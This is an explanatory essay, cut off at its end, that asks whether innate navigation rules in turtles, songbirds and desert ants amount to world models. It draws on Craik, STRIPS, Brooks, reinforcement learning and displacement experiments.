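# Does hard-coded navigation contain a world model, and what does the term add to stored information?

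## What do "world model" and "hard-coded" mean?

Some animals find their way through places that are new to them by following rules they inherited. A hatchling loggerhead turtle from a Florida beach swims alone into the circular current system of the North Atlantic and travels with it for years. An unlearned response to the Earth's magnetic field, whose strength and angle vary along the route, helps keep it there. A desert ant leaves its nest and takes a winding path over bare ground in search of food. Once it finds some, it walks almost straight home because it has kept a running estimate of the direction and distance back, a method biologists call path integration.

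Both cases raise the question of whether the inherited rule contains a model of the world or merely suits the world, as a key suits a lock without describing it. If the rule does contain a model, there is aiteration of the second question, which is what the word "model" adds to the plainer statement that the animal stores useful information and acts on it. The answers depend largely on how the terms are defined. "World model" has meant different things to psychologists, roboticists and computer scientists over eighty years, and people use "hard-coded" to describe both where a rule comes from and how rigid it is, which are separate matters.

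### How the term got its meanings

The idea of a world model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) described three steps by which thought can predict events. A person translates an external process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from those to new symbols, and then translates the result back, for instance by building a bridge to the design. Machines can go through the same steps. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, which uses pulleys on levers to combine oscillations of several frequencies into a total that rises and falls as the tide does. Although the device looks nothing like the sea, Craik called it a model because it has "a similar relation-structure" to the process it imitates, by which he meant only that it works in the same way in the respects that matter at the time.

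Craik thought models were useful because they are cheaper, quicker or more convenient to work with than the real thing. Shipbuilders tested the design of the *Queen Mary* with a model in a tank because trying out plans on full-sized liners would be too expensive. Similarly, an organism with a "small-scale model" in its head of both external reality and its own possible actions could try out alternatives before acting, and could avoid a danger without first suffering it. He also acknowledged that any working model is an analogy and must differ from what it represents in some respect.

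The tide predictor learned nothing. Its designer chose the arrangement of pulleys and levers before it made any predictions. Craik's definition of a model covers what a thing is like and how it works, but not how it came to be that way, so the turtle and the ant could meet it without having learned to navigate.

Psychologists later developed Craik's suggestion into the theory of mental models, which holds that seeing a scene or understanding a sentence produces a mental model, and that we reason by manipulating it. A more recent reading, *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, takes three ideas from Craik: that models represent things by being similar to them in structure, that their main function is prediction, and that the brain is a regulator, meaning a system that keeps some quantity within acceptable limits. These ideas fit together well, but they don't have to occur together. For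 example, a tide predictor doesn't regulate anything, and a simple thermostat regulates a room's temperature without making predictions.

Artificial intelligence researchers gave the phrase a narrower meaning when they took it up. Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described a planning program for a robot at SRI, a research institute in California. A "world model" in their program was a set of logical statements describing one state of affairs, such as where the robot and the box were. It did not include the rules for how actions change that state, which were stored separately in descriptions called operators. Each operator had a precondition, a list of statements to delete and a list of statements to add. Moving the robot from *a* to *b*, for example, deletes the statement that it is at *a*, adds the statement that it is at *b*, and leaves the statements about the boxes unchanged. The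 program looked for a chain of operators that would lead from the initial world model to one in which the goal was true.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can learn from reward by trial and error, came to use "model" in nearly the opposite sense. There, a model is anything that gives the next state and reward for a current state and action. Richard Sutton's Dyna programs, from 1990, learned such a model while acting and used it to plan, alternating between the real task and the model. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the lineage from Craik's surrogate, which lets an organism simulate events before it acts, to Sutton's loop of learning, planning and acting.

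In the same year, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that robots could mostly do without such models. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail, so the trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough. His practical complaint was that the SRI robot, which used STRIPS for planning, moved about in bare, carefully lit rooms among large painted blocks, and that twenty years later nobody had made the approach work as well in an ordinary office.

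Brooks's own robots tied sensing closely to movement. One of them, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with a strength that decreased with the square of the distance. It added up the pushes and moved in the resulting direction. Allen would sit in the middle of a room until people approached, then scurry away.

Brooks's robots did not follow the slogan strictly. He described Allen's system of pushes as an "internal representation", and another layer of the program used odometry, a record of the robot's own travel, to check its progress towards distant places. *Intelligence without Representation*, a history that shares its title with an earlier paper by Brooks, recounts that critics often took him to want no representation at all. Allen did have some internal variables, and Brooks's case against detailed internal copies of the world is much stronger than any case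 against internal variables as such.

World models came back into favour with deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks on examples or by trial and error. According to Quanta Magazine's 2025 article *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, these networks could build internal approximations of their training environments and use them for narrow tasks like driving a virtual racing car. The article also lists points still in dispute, including whether a world model is innate, learned or both.

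Researchers admit that they now use "world model" loosely. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, the term still has a fairly precise meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to a learned transition model together with a predictor of reward, but others apply it to video generators that model neither actions nor rewards. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes a practical problem this causes. A vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its pictures look, and a reinforcement learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task, so their results cannot be compared. Outside the technical literature, the term is used even more loosely. In *What is an internal world model anyway?*, published on The Last Word on Nothing, the writer recalls a conference speaker who scoffed that AI had no internal world model. Her technically minded friends then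 told her the phrase was meaningless because AI obviously has one, namely the network's nodes and weights.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls the meaning of "world model" "surprisingly ambiguous" and observes that one can view even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as implicitly containing a model. Zhu's own definition is broad. It covers any learned representation of how an environment is arranged, what condition it is in or how it changes, as long as this helps a system to understand, predict or decide.

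Requiring a world model to be learned is reasonable for someone who builds learning machines, but it would exclude the turtle's inherited rule, whatever that rule contains. It would exclude Kelvin's tide predictor too. To leave the question open, the definition has to drop the word "learned". In the broad sense, a world model is anything inside a system that stands for the system's surroundings, however it got there.

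### Correlation, state and transition

"Stands for" still covers at least three different relations, and a thermostat is enough to tell them apart.

The weakest meaning of "world model" is correlation with the world. The plastic case of a thermostat swells very slightly as the room warms, so measuring its width would help someone guess the temperature. Mutual information is the standard measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is given in bits. If the width revealed only whether the room was above or below 20 degrees, and both were equally likely beforehand, it would carry one bit of information about the temperature. The correlation exists even though nothing in the thermostat responds to the width of the case. Mutual information is also symmetrical, so the room's temperature carries exactly as much information about the case's width as the width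 carries about the temperature.

A state representation is an internal variable that tracks how things are now. Suppose the thermostat measures the room temperature once a minute and stores the reading, which the switch then uses. Unlike the width of the case, this reading controls the heating, so if a fault changes it from 14 to 24, the heating stays off in a cold room until the next measurement corrects the reading. The ant's running estimate of the way home is also a state representation, as is the much larger set of statements that Nilsson and Fikes called a world model.

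A transition model contains information about what would happen next after each possible action in each situation. Give the thermostat two more numbers: with the heater on, the room gains one degree every ten minutes, and with the heater off it loses one degree an hour. If the owner wants 20 degrees at seven in the morning and the room stands at 14, the device can now work out that it must start heating at six. Computer scientists write the general case as

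$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

the probability of each possible next state $s_{t+1}$, given the present state $s_t$ and the action $a_t$. The formula asks for more than a forecast. A weather report gives tomorrow's temperature whatever the listener does, whereas a transition model has to cover the actions that the system does not take as well as the one it does.

Having one of these does not guarantee having the next. The stored reading of 14 degrees does not determine what an hour of heating would do. In AI, *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) similarly separates the state, which represents the current environment, from the dynamics, which govern how the state changes under actions. The Shanghai team find two overlapping uses of "world model" in the literature. One emphasizes understanding the present situation and the other emphasizes prediction. They see this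 as a difference of emphasis rather than a choice between incompatible definitions, and they may well be right for a large artificial system that should do both. An animal that tracked its state but had no transition model would be a harder case, because it would have a world model under the first use but not the second.

### Policies, tables and inherited rules

A policy assigns an action to each situation, or to each situation and goal. Zhu's formal version is

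$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of everything the agent has observed and done so far, $g$ is its goal, and $\pi$ gives the probability of each action. A policy that always picks the same action in the same circumstances is a special case. When the agent can observe the full state of a known environment, the present state can replace the history. "Turn the heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21" is already a policy, if a small one (between the two temperatures the heater stays as it was, so the rule needs a little history).

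A policy is a rule for which action follows which situation, however the system stores it. At one extreme, the system stores it as a lookup table, a list of separate situation-action pairs with no shared structure. The thermostat that must have the room warm by seven could work this way. An engineer could do the arithmetic at the factory and install only the answers: at 14 degrees start at six, at 15 degrees start at ten past, at 16 degrees start at twenty past, and so on. The room would warm up at the same times as before, but the device would no longer contain the heating rates. If the owner replaced the heater with one twice as powerful, the original thermostat would need one new number, while the table would need a new entry on nearly every line.

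*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) draws a related distinction between explicit and implicit world models. An explicit world model is a transition model that the system can query directly to simulate what an action would lead to. In an implicit one, the predictive structure is part of the learned representations or the policy, where it influences behaviour but doesn't support direct simulation. It is fair to ask whether the table of starting times is an implicit model or only the result of a model that the engineer used and left out of the system. The same question applies to the turtle, with natural selection in place of the engineer.

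Behaviour is hard-coded when evolution or a designer fixes its rule before the individual has any relevant experience. It is learned when the individual's own experience sets or changes the rule. Some computer programs imitate evolution by running many fixed policies, keeping the ones that earn the most reward, varying those slightly and running them again. Good policies emerge after enough rounds, even though no single agent learns anything while it runs.

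This distinction is independent of all the earlier ones. The thermostat ends up with a transition model whether the factory installs the two heating rates or the thermostat measures them during its first week in the house. Likewise, a designer can write a lookup table, or a system can build one entry by entry through trial and error. We therefore can't infer a rule's form from the fact that it is hard-coded.

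Innate behavior can be flexible. Brooks's simplest robots, Tom and Jerry, were toy cars with four one-bit infrared sensors and a program that fitted on a single chip of 256 logic gates. The program never changed, but the cars could avoid obstacles, wander about and follow moving objects because it responded to fresh sensor readings. An animal's inherited procedure can work the same way. An ant inherits a way of keeping track of its own movements, and the resulting estimate of its position differs on every trip because it depends on where the ant has just walked.

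Many behaviours are also partly innate and partly learned. A gazelle calf stands minutes after birth and can run half an hour later, which leaves little time to learn, yet its running improves with practice. It helps to ask separately where the procedure, the fixed quantities it relies on and the current values it works with come from, because an animal may inherit one of these, learn another and pick up the third afresh each time it sets out.

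## How do innate navigation rules work, and what do they take for granted?

An inherited rule works only where the surroundings are regular in some respect. The rule takes that regularity for granted only in the sense that the animal does well while it holds and goes wrong when it fails, whether or not anything inside the animal represents it. Loggerhead hatchlings, young migratory birds and desert ants rely on different regularities and inherit different kinds of rule. The hatchling has a fixed response to a cue it is currently sensing, while the ant has a fixed procedure for keeping a variable up to date. Young birds fall somewhere in between, and biologists still disagree about how much the birds know about their own position.

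### Loggerhead hatchlings

The Gulf Stream carries turtle hatchlings from Florida into the North Atlantic gyre, a circular system of warm currents. Those that stray into water of the wrong temperature soon die. The open sea offers few landmarks, but turtles can detect two features of the Earth's magnetic field that vary across the gyre. One is inclination, the angle at which the field lines meet the Earth's surface, which is zero at the magnetic equator and 90 degrees at the magnetic poles. The other is intensity, the strength of the field, which also tends to increase towards the poles. Because the two vary along somewhat different lines, together they narrow down a region better than either does alone.

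*Magnetic maps in animal navigation* (Lohmann, Goforth and colleagues, 2022) describes the first tests of whether turtles use these readings. Researchers tethered hatchlings in a water-filled arena surrounded by a magnetic coil and changed one property of the field while holding the other constant. The turtles swam south-southwest when the inclination was typical of the gyre's northern boundary and northeast when it was typical of the southern boundary. When researchers changed the intensity instead, the turtles swam east at a strength found near North Carolina and west at one they would first meet near Portugal. All four directions point back into the gyre.

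Most of the combinations in those tests do not exist anywhere on Earth, because inclination and intensity change together in nature. Lohmann, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Regional magnetic fields as navigational markers for sea turtles*, therefore reproduced the complete fields of three widely separated places along the migratory route. Turtles in a field like the one off northern Florida swam southeast, as Scientific American reported, and turtles in a field like the one near the southern end of the gyre swam west-northwest. In all three fields, the hatchlings chose a direction that would help keep them in the gyre and move them along it. They had never been in the ocean, so they could not have learned which way to swim there.

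Later tests extended the list to eight places. Nathan Putman and his collaborators compared two places at the same latitude on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Hatchlings swam southwest in the eastern field. In the western one, from near Puerto Rico, they swam northeast, towards currents that lead back to the American coast. This was the most surprising result, because many biologists had thought that animals could get latitude but not longitude from the magnetic field, which varies more from north to south than from east to west. Lohmann and colleagues suggest that the turtles recognise particular pairings of inclination and intensity, each of which prompts them to change direction, but don't conclude that hatchlings work out latitude or longitude.

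On that account, the hatchling senses the inclination and intensity, some inherited arrangement links those readings to a direction, and the turtle holds that direction with a compass sense. It doesn't need to remember how it got there or estimate where it is. This is close to the lookup table of the previous section. The absence of any response at several places on the route also fits a lookup table. Simulations of the currents suggest that a turtle can drift safely at those places, so natural selection would not have favoured an inherited direction there, whereas a general rule such as "swim towards the middle of the gyre" would presumably produce one.

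The rule can't be a list of exact matches, because the hatchlings in the earliest tests responded sensibly to fields that no turtle has ever encountered. Either the rule covers a range of similar fields or each property of the field has some effect by itself. Eight locations are too few to show how the rule works between them. The experiments show that the present field is enough to set a direction, but not whether the turtle's past also has an effect. Lohmann and colleagues note that the field around an animal early in life seems to alter its later responses in ways nobody yet understands, so "inherited" doesn't necessarily mean that genes alone fix the response. They also say that "magnetic map", the usual name for this ability, implies nothing about what kind of internal representation the animal has, if any.

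Hatchlings swim weakly compared with the currents, but their swimming still affects where they end up. Putman's group put the hatchlings' responses into a detailed simulation of ocean circulation and found that swimming in the right direction for one to three hours a day greatly increased the chance of staying in warm water. The routes of wild turtles recorded in *First satellite tracks of neonate sea turtles redefine the ‘lost years’* give some support, because they resembled the simulated routes. The turtles went clockwise overall, but they often left the outer currents, and their routes were much more varied than a simple circuit. The inherited rule therefore biases a drifting turtle's path without specifying a route.

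The rule depends on a given magnetic field matching a given part of the gyre, but that match changes because the Earth's field drifts over the years. Individual hatchlings don't need to detect the drift, because turtles whose responses still suit the field are more likely to survive and breed. The population's rule therefore follows the drift, provided that selection is fast enough. Where selection stops, an old response can persist after it is no longer useful. Lohmann and colleagues describe landlocked fish, descended from migratory Atlantic salmon, that still respond to magnetic fields from the Atlantic generations after their ancestors last went there. These fish also respond to fields from the Pacific, which is hard to explain if each response is a record of somewhere their ancestors swam. The coil experiments show on a small scale how the rule fails when the field doesn't match the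 location, since a hatchling in a Florida tank, surrounded by the magnetic field found off Portugal, swims as a turtle off Portugal should.

Older turtles can attach a new meaning to a magnetic field, which the hatchling's rule doesn't allow for. In *Learned magnetic map cues and two mechanisms of magnetoreception in turtles* (2025), Goforth, Lohmann and colleagues worked with captive juvenile loggerheads, which perform what the researchers call a dance when they expect food. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Dancing turtles unlock scientific discovery* (2025) describes them raising their heads out of the water, opening their mouths, flapping their flippers and spinning in circles. Over two months, each turtle spent equal time in two magnetic fields copied from real places but, according to Scientific American, received food in only one. The turtles came to dance in the field associated with food. Cosmos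 reports that the team tested them again four months later, using the amount they danced to measure what they remembered.

The turtles must have learned which of the two laboratory fields came with food, because evolution could not have prepared them for that. But their dancing in a bucket doesn't show that they can navigate. The evidence that juveniles can steer with magnetic information comes from an earlier experiment on a different species. Researchers caught young green turtles at their feeding grounds in Florida and exposed them to magnetic fields matching those 337 kilometres to the north or south. Turtles exposed to the northern field swam south and those exposed to the southern field swam north, as if trying to get home. How a turtle gets from the hatchling's rule to this ability is unknown. The two could be separate systems, or the inherited responses could be a framework that experience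 fills in.

### Young birds with an inherited heading

Many songbirds make their first autumn migration alone and at night, to a wintering area they have never seen. The standard explanation is the "clock-and-compass" programme. A young bird inherits a compass direction and a rough length of time to keep flying in it, and in some populations a second direction and time to follow the first. If it flies at speed $v$ for a time $t_i$ on each heading $\theta_i$, it ends up at

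$$\mathbf{x}_{\text{end}} = \mathbf{x}_{\text{start}} + \sum_i v\,t_i\,(\sin\theta_i,\ \cos\theta_i),$$

where each pair gives the distance east and north. The bird needs the headings and the times. It does not need to do the addition, because flying over Europe does it, and it doesn't need to represent the starting point or the end point. So the theory makes a sharp prediction. If someone moves the bird 600 kilometres to one side before it sets off, it should spend the winter 600 kilometres to one side of its usual quarters.

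The evidence that birds inherit the heading is very good. Helbig (1996), in *Genetic basis, mode of inheritance and evolutionary changes of migratory directions*, reviews experiments on the blackcap, a small warbler. Blackcaps from southwest Germany migrate southwest to the western Mediterranean, while those from eastern Austria fly southeast around the eastern end of the Mediterranean and then turn south towards East Africa. Helbig and his colleagues hand-raised nestlings from both populations and tested them at one site in round cages, where a bird that wants to migrate hops or flutters in its preferred direction. In the first half of the season, the two groups' directions differed by about 90 degrees. Midway through the season, the Austrian birds turned about 45 degrees clockwise, as their wild relatives do, although they had not left the cage.

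Helbig then crossed the two populations. From 35 mixed pairs he raised 68 young, and their headings fell between those of the parental groups, with no more scatter than either. The headings of the next generation, 26 birds from seven pairs of these hybrids, were far more scattered, and their range was wider than that of both original populations. Helbig took this as a sign that only a few genes strongly affect the direction.

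The hybrids' heading, halfway between southwest and southeast, points at the Alps, and beyond them the Mediterranean and the desert. A bird that had inherited two destinations, or some knowledge of the barriers between them, might be expected to choose one side or the other. The hybrids also seem to have inherited something much more like an angle, which crossbreeding can average regardless of what lies in that direction. Natural selection acts against birds that inherit this heading, and few blackcaps are found on high Alpine passes.

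Hybrids don't always average their parents' directions. In *Do first-time avian migrants know where they are going*, Chernetsov and Utvenko (2025) describe willow warblers in central Sweden, where a subspecies that migrates southwest interbreeds with one that migrates southeast. Tracked hybrids followed one parental direction or the other, apparently because one genetic variant suppresses the effect of another. This keeps the young off a dangerous intermediate course, but the mechanism, like averaging, requires no knowledge of geography.

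An inherited heading can also change quickly. Before 1960 blackcaps seldom spent the winter in Britain, but by the late 1980s thousands did. Researchers caught 40 in southwest England, bred them in Germany and tested 41 of their young. The young preferred to head west-northwest, while a control group headed southwest. In parts of central Europe, the share of blackcaps that fly west-northwest had risen from almost nothing to between 7 and 11 per cent in about thirty years. Helbig lists milder winters, food at bird tables and a shorter journey among the possible reasons. In earlier times most birds that inherited this heading presumably died, and it became useful when conditions in Britain changed.

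Experiments on captive birds show what a bird inherits, but the best-known test of how it uses this took place in the wild. Between 1948 and 1962 the Dutch ornithologist A. C. Perdeck caught migrating starlings on the coast of the Netherlands, put a ring on each bird's leg, and flew 11,247 juveniles and 3,588 adults to Switzerland and 2,703 juveniles and 885 adults to Spain. His results depended on people happening to find the birds. *Revisiting Perdeck's massive avian migration experiments debunks alternative social interpretations* (Pot, Visser and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the headings from his paper records, counting only birds found in the same season and more than 50 kilometres from where they were released. In the table, 180 degrees is south and 270 degrees is west.

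| Starlings | Number found | Mean heading (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Juveniles released in the Netherlands during the Swiss experiment | 100 | 220° (213–227°) |
| Juveniles released in Switzerland | 64 | 237° (231–243°) |
| Adults released in Switzerland, found in autumn | 12 | 211° (180–232°) |
| Adults released in Switzerland, found in winter | 12 | 293° (263–310°) |
| Juveniles released in Spain | 18 | 246° (239–254°) |
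| Adults released in Spain, found in winter | 5 | 287° (245–314°) |

Starlings caught in the Netherlands normally winter in an area that includes northern France and the British Isles. The juveniles released in Switzerland kept flying southwest and ended up in southern France and northern Spain, much as the formula predicts. The adults released there also began by flying southwest, but by winter they had turned northwest, towards the region where, unlike the juveniles, they had presumably spent an earlier winter. The adult results come from very few birds, although they are consistent across the two release sites.

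Starlings travel in flocks, and Perdeck worried that his juveniles had simply joined the local birds. Pot and colleagues tested this with ring records that Perdeck didn't have. Swiss starlings ringed in autumn flew on average at 215 degrees, a more southerly heading than the displaced juveniles took, and they regularly crossed to North Africa, which none of the displaced juveniles did. Starlings in Spain mostly stayed there, while the juveniles released among them moved on. It also made no difference whether juveniles had travelled with adults.

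The headings alone would be weaker evidence. The displaced juveniles' headings differed by 22 degrees from those of the Swiss birds, but also by 17 degrees from those of the juveniles released at home, which they were supposed to have kept. Pot and colleagues think the North Sea coast had deflected the birds at home, which is plausible. The Spanish result and the absence of journeys to Africa are harder to explain by copying. But the analysis rules out only the copying of local birds, and Pot and colleagues leave open whether some learning contributes to the heading.

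Other evidence suggests that some species use more than a clock and compass. *Juvenile Songbirds Compensate for Displacement to Oceanic Islands during Autumn Migration* reports an experiment in which researchers moved young birds of three long-distance species 1,100 kilometres from Denmark to the Faroe Islands. In Denmark, 29 birds had preferred 236 degrees, the normal southwesterly course. On the Faroes, where that course leads out into the Atlantic, 25 birds preferred 168 degrees. Birds following only a fixed heading should not have changed direction. Chernetsov and Utvenko report that young cuckoos taken 1,800 kilometres east, from the Baltic coast to Kazan in Russia, also got back to their usual route.

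Some birds seem to respond to magnetic fields more like hatchling turtles do. Captive pied flycatchers from central Europe made their programmed turn from southwest to southeast only if they experienced the sequence of fields along the route at about the right times. A constant field from either end of the journey didn't produce the turn. Young thrush nightingales in Sweden put on extra fat when exposed to the magnetic field of northern Egypt, where their relatives prepare to cross the Sahara. A repeat of the experiment found this effect only early in the season; later, all the birds fattened whatever the field. Chernetsov and Utvenko infer that many first-time migrants have a heading supplemented by a few inherited beacons, which is more than a bare heading but less than a complete map. They also warn that the experiments are scattered across species and that few have been independently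 replicated.

So the first-year starling and the first-year cuckoo may well have different rules. A bird that does rely on a fixed heading takes for granted that its winter quarters lie in that direction from wherever it sets out. It has an internal variable of a kind, since something in it must track how far the season has advanced. But moving the bird sideways doesn't change that variable, so the bird has nothing to correct. A heading also doesn't include what lies along the way. Juvenile streaked shearwaters fly straight across the main island of Japan on their first migration, while the adults of this seabird species avoid land and go around it.

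### The desert ant's running sum

Ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* use path integration on trips that may take them more than 100 metres from the nest. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* explains that they judge direction mainly from the position of the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, with help from other cues such as a steady wind. They measure distance mainly with their legs. They combine direction and distance into a running estimate of the way home, which biologists call the home vector.

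If the ant walks distances $d_i$ on compass headings $\theta_i$, the home vector after any number of legs is

$$\mathbf{h} = -\sum_i d_i\,(\sin\theta_i,\ \cos\theta_i).$$

Except for the minus sign, this is the same sum that the migrating bird performs by flying. The ant performs it internally (or does something that comes to nearly the same thing), so the result is available to guide its next move. Suppose it walks 20 metres north, then 50 metres at 53 degrees, which is roughly northeast, and then 80 metres south. Rounded to the nearest metre or degree, the sum develops like this:

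| Leg | Walk | Change east | Change north | Way home after this leg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m at 0° | 0 m | +20 m | 20 m at 180° |
| 2 | 50 m at 53° | +40 m | +30 m | 64 m at 219° |
| 3 | 80 m at 180° | 0 m | −80 m | 50 m at 307° |

After walking 150 metres, the ant is 40 metres east and 30 metres south of its nest, so it should go 50 metres northwest to get home. It doesn't need to remember the three legs, only two numbers that it updates with each step. The last column shows that the ant has an estimate of the way home at every point of the trip, so it can head back from wherever it finds food.

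If someone picks up this ant at the end of the third leg and puts it down 100 metres further east, its home vector stays the same because the ant hasn't walked. It should then walk 50 metres northwest and arrive 100 metres east of the nest. A cue that marked the nest itself would lead the ant to the entrance, if the ant could sense it from that far away.

In 2006, biologists from Ulm and Zurich used a displacement of this kind to find out how the ants measure distance. They trained ants in Tunisia to walk along a narrow channel from the nest to a feeder 10 metres away, then moved them from the feeder to a parallel channel with no nest. Each ant set off in the home direction with a piece of food, then turned round and began pacing back and forth, which is how a desert ant searches for its nest. Normal ants centred their search 10.20 metres from the release point, almost exactly where the nest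 would have been.

Before release, the team altered the legs of two groups of 25 ants. One group walked home on stilts made of pig bristles glued to their legs, and the other on stumps, with the lower part of each leg cut off. If an ant measures distance by its strides, it should walk home the same number of strides it took on the way out, so longer strides should take it too far. The ants on stilts searched at 15.30 metres and the ants on stumps at 5.75 metres.

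The team put the ants back in the nest and tested them again after they had made another trip to the feeder on their altered legs. The ants on stilts now searched at 10.55 metres and the ants on stumps at 10.25 metres, with no significant difference between the groups. This rules out the possibility that the operation had merely confused or weakened the ants. It also shows that the ant's navigation procedure takes for granted that its strides are the same length out and back. If they are, any error in the distance cancels, so the ant doesn't need to have the true length of its stride built in. A constant error in its sky compass would cancel in the same way.

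A step count alone predicts the direction of the ants' errors better than their size. High-speed film of other ants gave average strides of 13.0 millimetres on normal legs, 14.8 on stilts and 8.6 on stumps. Ten metres is about 770 normal strides, so a step count alone predicts a search at around 11.4 metres on stilts and 6.6 on stumps. The ants on stumps came reasonably close, but those on stilts went nearly four metres further than predicted. The researchers attributed the gap to walking speed, because faster ants take longer strides, and corrected the prediction for stilts to 14.25 metres. But the correction assumed a speed of 0.48 metres a second, and the ants on stilts had averaged only 0.29. The same team later filmed the strides in more detail, adjusted for body size and stepping rate, and reported that predictions and search distances agreed.

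"Step counter" is too simple a description of how the ants measure distance. *Two distance memories in desert ants* describes a second distance gauge, which uses optic flow, the apparent movement of the ground past the eyes, and reports that how the two gauges combine is still unclear. The ants also cope with hills. An ant that climbs over a hill walks further than the horizontal distance it covers, yet its home vector stays accurate on hilly routes, according to *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector*, so the inherited procedure evidently makes some allowance for slope.

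The ant's navigation system also includes a response for when the home vector is wrong. The nest entrance is a tiny hole, and if the ant's compass shifts by 3 degrees between the outward and homeward journeys, the ant will miss it by 2.6 metres after a 50-metre walk. *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants* notes that small errors in the compass, the distance gauge or the addition can leave the ant well away from its nest, and that longer trips should make the estimate less certain. An ant that finds no nest at the end of its home vector begins a spiralling search. Pfeffer, Wahl and Wolf (2020) studied this search in two species in *Accuracy and spread of nest search behaviour in the Saharan silver ant*. Buehlmann (2018) calls path integration innate and essential in unfamiliar terrain, but adds that ants also use visual guidance to follow a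 route accurately. Whether ants ever combine their visual memories with the home vector to form a map is much disputed.

### What each rule relies on

Suppose two ants from different nests meet at the same dead beetle. They see the same sand and sky, but one has to go north to get home and the other has to go west. Nothing they can sense at that moment determines which way each should go. Each ant relies on a pair of numbers it has updated on its way there, and a list of responses to present cues could do the same job only if it included those numbers among the cues. By contrast, as far as anyone has shown, two turtle hatchlings in the same magnetic field should swim the same way even if currents brought them there from opposite directions, which is good enough for staying in the gyre.

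This is why researchers misdirect a hatchling by changing the field it currently senses, but misdirect an ant by interfering with the relation between its outward journey and its journey home. In the terms of the previous section, the ant has a state representation and the hatchling's response doesn't require one, although evolution fixed both rules in advance. The table lists what each animal depends on, with the starling as the example of a young bird with a fixed heading.

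| Case | Fixed before experience | Varies within a life | Assumption relied on | How the behaviour fails when it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loggerhead hatchling | Swimming directions for particular magnetic conditions | The field it senses from place to place; older turtles also learn which fields go with food | The same field goes with the same part of the gyre as it did for the turtle's ancestors | It swims in a direction that suits somewhere else and may leave the warm water |
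| Young starling | A heading and a rough length of journey | Progress through the season; after one winter, a goal to return to | The winter quarters lie in that direction and at that distance from where it sets out | It keeps its heading and winters to one side of the usual area |
| Desert ant | The procedure for adding up movements, and the search that follows | The home vector, on every trip; visual memories of the route | Strides and compass measure alike on the way out and back, and only its own legs move the ant | It walks to the wrong spot, too far on stilts or shifted sideways after being carried, and then searches there |

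## Does a rule that fits the world contain information about it?

A young starling inherits a heading that fits the location of its winter quarters so well that a scientist who knew the heading could roughly guess where they are. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether the heading therefore contains information about that location. They mostly agree about what the bird does, but they disagree here because "information" can mean either a correlation that an outsider could measure or something that the animal itself has and uses.

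### Adaptation as inherited knowledge

The case for saying yes owes most to Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. Immanuel Kant had claimed that people bring the ideas of space, time and causation to experience and do not learn them from it. In *Kant's Doctrine of the A Priori in the Light of Contemporary Biology* (1941), Lorenz asked why these unlearned ideas suit the world so well. He answered that the brain evolved by coping with the world, so its ways of organising experience fit the world for the same reason that a fish's fin is "adapted to the water before the fish hatches". He compared the relation between how things appear to us and how they are to that between "a simplified model and the real thing".

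But if evolved fit is enough to make the brain's categories a model of the world, it's hard to see why the fin isn't also a model of water. Lorenz later went some way towards accepting this. In *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965), he credited the psychologist Donald Campbell with noticing that a species gains information about its environment by a procedure virtually identical to pure induction, meaning generalisation from cases without deductive reasoning. The species then stores the information in its genes.

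In *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information*, the philosopher Derek Browne reconstructs the argument behind this. Lorenz thought that a close fit between behaviour and environment always needs explaining, and that the information for it could come only from learning during an animal's life or from natural selection before it. Isolation experiments distinguish the two by withholding only the experience that could teach the behaviour. A young bird might have food, light and exercise but never hear its species' song. If it sings the song anyway, the information for the song's particular form must come from natural selection. The hand-raised blackcaps and the hatchlings that had never been in the ocean also showed their behaviour without the experience that could have taught it.

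Female sticklebacks normally court males with red bellies, and they don't need to learn to. In one population on the Olympic Peninsula, in the northwestern United States, the males turned jet black about 8,000 years ago in response to predators. Yet when females from this population had a free choice between a black male and a red one, they chose the red one five times out of six. Browne, who takes the case from the biologist Ernst Mayr, grants that it is natural to say these fish have inherited information about what good mates looked like 8,000 years ago.

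Richard Dawkins extends the idea from instincts to the whole body. A horned lizard in the Mojave Desert has skin that looks like sand and small stones, so a zoologist who had never seen the desert could work out from the skin what it looks like. In *The Genetic Book of the Dead* (2024), Dawkins writes that the animal "embodies a model of past environments". The model is also a prediction that the future will be much like the past, which he calls "as-if" and unconscious. The lizard's survival depends on that prediction, and one that strays onto a golf green will soon be caught by a bird of prey. Dawkins believes that every organ and cell contains a similar description, most of which nobody can read yet. In an earlier contribution to Edge's *What Scientific Term or Concept Ought to Be More Widely Known?* (2017), he compared an animal's features to keys from which a knowledgeable zoologist could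 reconstruct some of the locks. This is a fair answer to the objection that a key merely fits its lock, because a locksmith can learn a good deal about a lock from its key.

A zoologist who inferred ancestral habitat from the magnetic responses of landlocked salmon would wrongly place some of their Atlantic ancestors in the Pacific. An inherited response can extend beyond the conditions that shaped it, so the zoologist needs to know which parts of the response were shaped by selection.

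It also matters whether the description belongs to the gene pool or to the individual animal. Dawkins, in *Summer read*, attributes it to the gene pool, which averages over the successes and failures of many ancestors, and treats each individual as a sample from that pool. If he is right, it may be true that a species carries information about its surroundings but misleading to say the same of one turtle.

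### Two coasts

Imagine two populations of turtles of equal size. One hatches on a coast that faces east, and its hatchlings inherit a tendency to swim east. The other hatches on a coast that faces west, and its hatchlings inherit a tendency to swim west. Mutual information measures how much a turtle's heading $H$ reveals about its coast $C$:

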